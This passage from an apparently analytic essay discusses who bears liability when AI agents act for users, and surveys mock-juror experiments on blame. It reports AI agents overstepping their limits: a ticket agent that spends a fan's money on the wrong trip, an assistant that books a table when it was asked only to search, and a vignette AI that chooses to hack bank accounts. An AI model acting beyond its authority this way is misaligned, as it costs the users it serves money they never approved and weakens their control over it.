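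Terms of use can remove much of the protection such a promise gives. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms told users to evaluate the accuracy of the software's output, with human review where appropriate, and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under a similar limit, a fan who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $300, and one with a free account at most $100. Some states restrict such limits in consumer contracts.

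The fan who confirmed the purchase has a reasonable claim only because the screen left out the state, much as the homeowner's claim depended on whether the prompt identified the house. The screen said only "Portland", so the fan's "yes" shows consent to the price and date but not to a journey across the country.

The developer cannot point to any approval of the overnight ticket. It can argue that the fan accepted the risk of mistakes by letting the agent buy unsupervised, and the $400 limit suggests how much risk. But the fan gave the agent permission to buy tickets for a show in Maine, and that permission did not extend to spending the money on something else.

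*Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) recounts a Forbes report about Jason Yeh, an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open restaurant reservations. The assistant booked a table, leaving Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The restaurant could reasonably say it had held a table for him. Yeh's better complaint was about the assistant, because he had asked it only to search.

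Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, argues that permission to read something should not automatically become permission to act. She says that before companies release an assistant, they should decide who will investigate its unauthorised actions and how users will get their money back. Few people would sue over a $200 fee or a $300 ticket, so a clear refund policy would probably help users more than a right to damages.

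## Whom people blame: experiments with lay judges and mock jurors

Few people would sue over a $300 ticket, but when larger losses reach American courts, a jury often decides whether a later act was a superseding cause and how to divide the fault. The jury in *Benavides* put 67% of the fault on the driver. Psychologists have tested such judgments by asking thousands of people about vignettes, short invented stories in which a person and a machine both contribute to some harm. Hart and Honoré argued that judges rely on common sense about causes, and these experiments help show how ordinary people apply it to AI.

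### A request for money and a hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies in which British and American adults judged the same fictional crime. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They rated each party separately, so the scores did not have to add up to 100. The 50 people in the first study gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45.

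The second study divided about 160 people among three versions. When Brown told the AI to hack the bank, he scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 47. When he asked only for money, he scored 50 and the AI scored 74. In the third version, he mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI chose both the goal and the means. The scores were almost the same as in the second version, at 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI. Brown's blame therefore depended mostly on whether he had chosen the hacking.

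An approval falls between the first two versions, because the agent proposes the means and the person consents to them. If jurors treated consent like an instruction, a click could add a lot to the person's blame, since Brown's blame was 37 points higher when he ordered the hacking. But in that version Brown intended a crime, whereas the bakery's programmer thought the command would delete old test files, so a careless click would probably add much less.

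In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human hacked the bank. The table compares how much blame humans and AI systems received for the same conduct.

| Conduct | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank as instructed | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Told the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
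| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more in every row. Each row compares two separately recruited groups, and the second was about seven years older on average, but age alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Carro and Lagnado think the reason is autonomy. A person can refuse to rob a bank, but participants may have assumed that an AI has to do what it is told. If that is why they blamed the human more, the extra blame is not obviously unfair.

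The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system to beat competitors despite learning from its own tests that it could attack banks. In the other, Brown asked only for money and left the system unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated Brown lower than people had in the second study, and significantly lower when he had asked only for money, even though in that version he had now also failed to supervise the AI. Their ratings of the AI stayed about the same. Even when Brown ordered the crime, they thought the developer was better able than he was to foresee it.

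This evidence suggests that an approver, such as a programmer sued by the bakery, could shift some of the blame to the developer by telling the jury what the developer knew about careless approvals. But the developer behaved badly in both versions, so the study can't show whether a careful developer would draw any blame away from the user.

The fifth study raises another doubt. It had no developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where Brown asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28. Adding almost anything to the list of contributors may therefore reduce the user's blame, whether or not the added contributor did anything wrong. A developer's lawyer could try the opposite and mention only an agent that proposed a command and a programmer who clicked "allow".

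### A human colleague or an AI

People also seem to hold an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the employee's teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in all. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The employee's teammate was an AI in some versions of the story and a person in others. Nothing in the story indicated which of the two had made the mistake.

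Participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI rather than a human. The difference appeared for both a filing error and serious misconduct. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, rating their own responsibility at 56 with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. This is surprising because most people prefer to blame somebody else for a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which helped to explain the difference.

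The analysis was not preregistered, but the same pattern appeared in four studies, which makes a fluke less likely. The effect may be smaller in court, where a log can show who did what. The effect is more worrying for someone whose employer or software supplier has lost the log, because a jury would have to guess who did what, and the participants in these studies guessed against the human.

### One option or six

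The 274 participants in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) oversaw a simulated delivery drone themselves instead of reading about someone else's mistake. Ten times, the drone ran into trouble and handed control to the participant, who had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but a decision-support system, which participants believed was an AI, greyed out all except four, two or one for some people and left all six available to others. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

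People with only one available action felt much less responsible than the rest. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so people who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

The single option resembles an approval prompt, since the person could only accept it or reject everything. People rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. On the first nine flights, they also decided faster and crashed less often than people given more options, because the support system had left them only the safe action. That second group had made more mistakes of their own by the last flight, which complicates the result because those mistakes may have added to their sense of responsibility.

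People with two options felt about as responsible for the last crash as those with six, even though no action could have prevented it. So a developer could make approvers feel responsible by adding a second button that does no good. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Feeling responsible doesn't show that an approver was at fault, but it could still discourage approvers from using their legal rights, as Elish feared.

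### Radiologists before mock jurors

The experiments that most resemble a lawsuit involve radiologists. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two malpractice cases. The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest in the other. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

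The same team later tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, but that the radiologist saw no bleeding and gave the patient a blood thinner. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, both before and after seeing it. The table combines both studies' brain-bleed results.

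| Study and version | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025, no AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025, the AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025, the AI also missed it and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| 2025, the AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026, the AI found it, one reading | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| 2026, the AI found it, two readings | 74 of 140 (53%) |

Overriding a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defence. The AI's warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again, so this is not necessarily a moral crumple zone. The effect of the second reading is harder to explain by the radiologist's control, because that reading did the patient no good but led about a fifth of the jurors to change sides. They may have taken it as a sign of care, or given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

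The approver of a harmful action is more like the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, since both went along with a machine that was wrong. Half the jurors found that radiologist liable, only slightly fewer than when there was no AI, so relying on the machine was a weak excuse until jurors heard how often it was wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic when they learn otherwise. This explanation fits sympathy for radiologists who contradict the AI better than sympathy for those who agree with it. Jurors may have found it more reasonable to rely on a system with a known error rate.

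The benefit of a second reading may not carry over to approvers either. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. The radiologist was also the only defendant in these stories. Jurors might blame the radiologist less if they could also blame the AI's developer, since adding a developer reduced the user's blame in the bank-hacking study.

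In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, another member of the team, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because the consequences of being wrong have become too serious. Patients would then have more unnecessary tests. A similar fear could lead approvers to accept whatever an agent proposes. The comparison is limited, though, because a radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI may leave a patient untreated, while a programmer who wrongly refuses a delete command usually only keeps some unneeded files.

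### Doctors who accept the AI's advice

A study of cancer treatment comes closer to human approval of an AI agent's action, because the doctor accepts or rejects a specific recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In the scenarios, an AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

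With the American participants, the researchers repeated an experiment from March 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and found the same pattern. Participants thought accepting the AI's advice was more reasonable than rejecting it when the AI recommended the standard dose, but rated the two choices about equally reasonable when it recommended an unusual dose. The German doctors judged the cases similarly. This matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and do not leave negligence to a lay jury.

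Accepting and rejecting the same advice also means giving different doses, so it helps to rearrange the American results by what the patient received.

| Dose the patient received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

The AI's support made the doctor's decision look somewhat more reasonable, by the same amount for either dose. Among the German public, the differences were 0.30 for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one. Someone who approves an agent's action might get a similar small benefit from having followed its proposal. But the doctor in the story was making a medical decision with an AI tool that the hospital used routinely. Jurors might be less lenient toward someone who clicked "allow" without reading the command.

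Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the treatment had harmed the patient. Their results therefore concern whether the doctor was careless, not whether the doctor's decision relieved anyone else of liability.

### Shared cars and manual modes

Much of this research grew out of earlier work on self-driving cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad et al. (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and a second monitored the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, with the first failing to swerve and the second failing to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

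The difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants. It was much smaller in some later studies, and only 2.6 points in a study of 2,000 people, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

A machine that was driving also received less blame when its monitor was a human (57 points) than when its monitor was another machine (68 points), although it had made the same mistake. Awad and Levine feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of faulty cars, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. A developer might conclude from the same figures that an approval step is worth having because it reduces the blame placed on the system, even if the human catches no errors.

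Later studies have narrowed this finding without overturning it. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people stories in which a single driver, human or machine, made a mistake and crashed, and the machine got more blame. So people are not always lenient towards machines, and their leniency may depend on there being a human to blame. Results from Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in offices. But Carro and Lagnado found that people blame an AI more than its user when the AI chooses a harmful method the user never asked for, and the faulty delete command in the bakery case is arguably a mistake of that kind.

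Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, tested whether people blame a human just because that person could have taken over. In one of their experiments, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly injured two people. Half learned that the car had a manual mode but its owner had chosen to let it drive itself. This half condemned the owner more than the other half did and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The researchers found the same pattern in stories about a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and an automated financial planner.

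In another experiment, 454 Americans considered a scenario in which a self-driving car injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, they saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and more readily imagined how that person might have prevented it. They did so even when they knew that the AI was less likely than a human to make a mistake.

This is the best experimental evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone, because blame rose even where the person had no time or ability to take over. But the owner chose to let the car drive, and some participants may have been judging that choice. The drone experiment also showed that people in the overseer's position can feel less responsible when they have no real alternative. If so, an approver who feels blameless could still face a jury that thinks they could have said no.

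### An experiment on the approval click

Based on these studies, jurors would probably blame a human approver somewhat more than a machine for the same mistake. The results give little support to a developer's claim that the approval was a superseding cause. Participants who blamed a human usually also blamed the machine or its maker. Even when Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank, participants gave the AI 62 out of 100 for causing the loss. None of these studies had participants judge whether the human's act should relieve the developer of all liability.

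These studies also differ from real jury trials. Jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, receive instructions on the law, and have to agree on a verdict that costs somebody money. The participants read a few paragraphs of undisputed facts, with no injured party or programmer in front of them.

No published experiment seems to have asked outsiders to judge a person who merely clicked "approve". The drone study comes closest to testing such a click, but it measured people's own sense of responsibility, not how others judged them. In the cancer study, outsiders judged someone who accepted an AI's proposal, but that person was a doctor making a considered decision.

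A better test could use the bakery case and change only the approval step. One group of mock jurors would read that the agent deleted the order records without asking. A second would read that the programmer had given it standing permission to delete files. A third would read that the programmer clicked "allow" on a raw command, and a fourth that the programmer clicked "allow" on a prompt that read "This will delete the bakery's live order records." Every participant would get a real jury instruction on superseding cause, decide whether the doctrine applied, and then divide 100% of the fault among the developer, the programmer and the bakery. If answers varied about as much as in the bank-hacking study, the researchers would need roughly 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

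To distinguish deserved blame from a crumple zone, the researchers would also need to measure how much control the programmer had. They could show the same two prompts to working programmers in the middle of a long session and count how many refused, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Suppose jurors put 15% of the fault on the programmer with no prompt and 40% with a raw command, but hardly any of the working programmers spotted the problem in that command. Most of the extra 25 points would then be blame for a mistake that few programmers in that position would have caught. If the clearer prompt led most programmers to refuse, jurors would have good reason to blame one who clicked "allow" anyway.

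The researchers could also tell half of each group that the developer knew how often its users approved dangerous commands, to test whether this shifts fault back to the developer, as the bank-hacking study suggests it might. They would need more participants to measure the effect within each group. Some participants should then discuss the case in juries of six and agree on a verdict, because a single juror who blames the programmer for everything might not persuade the other five. This would be expensive, since each jury would produce only one result.
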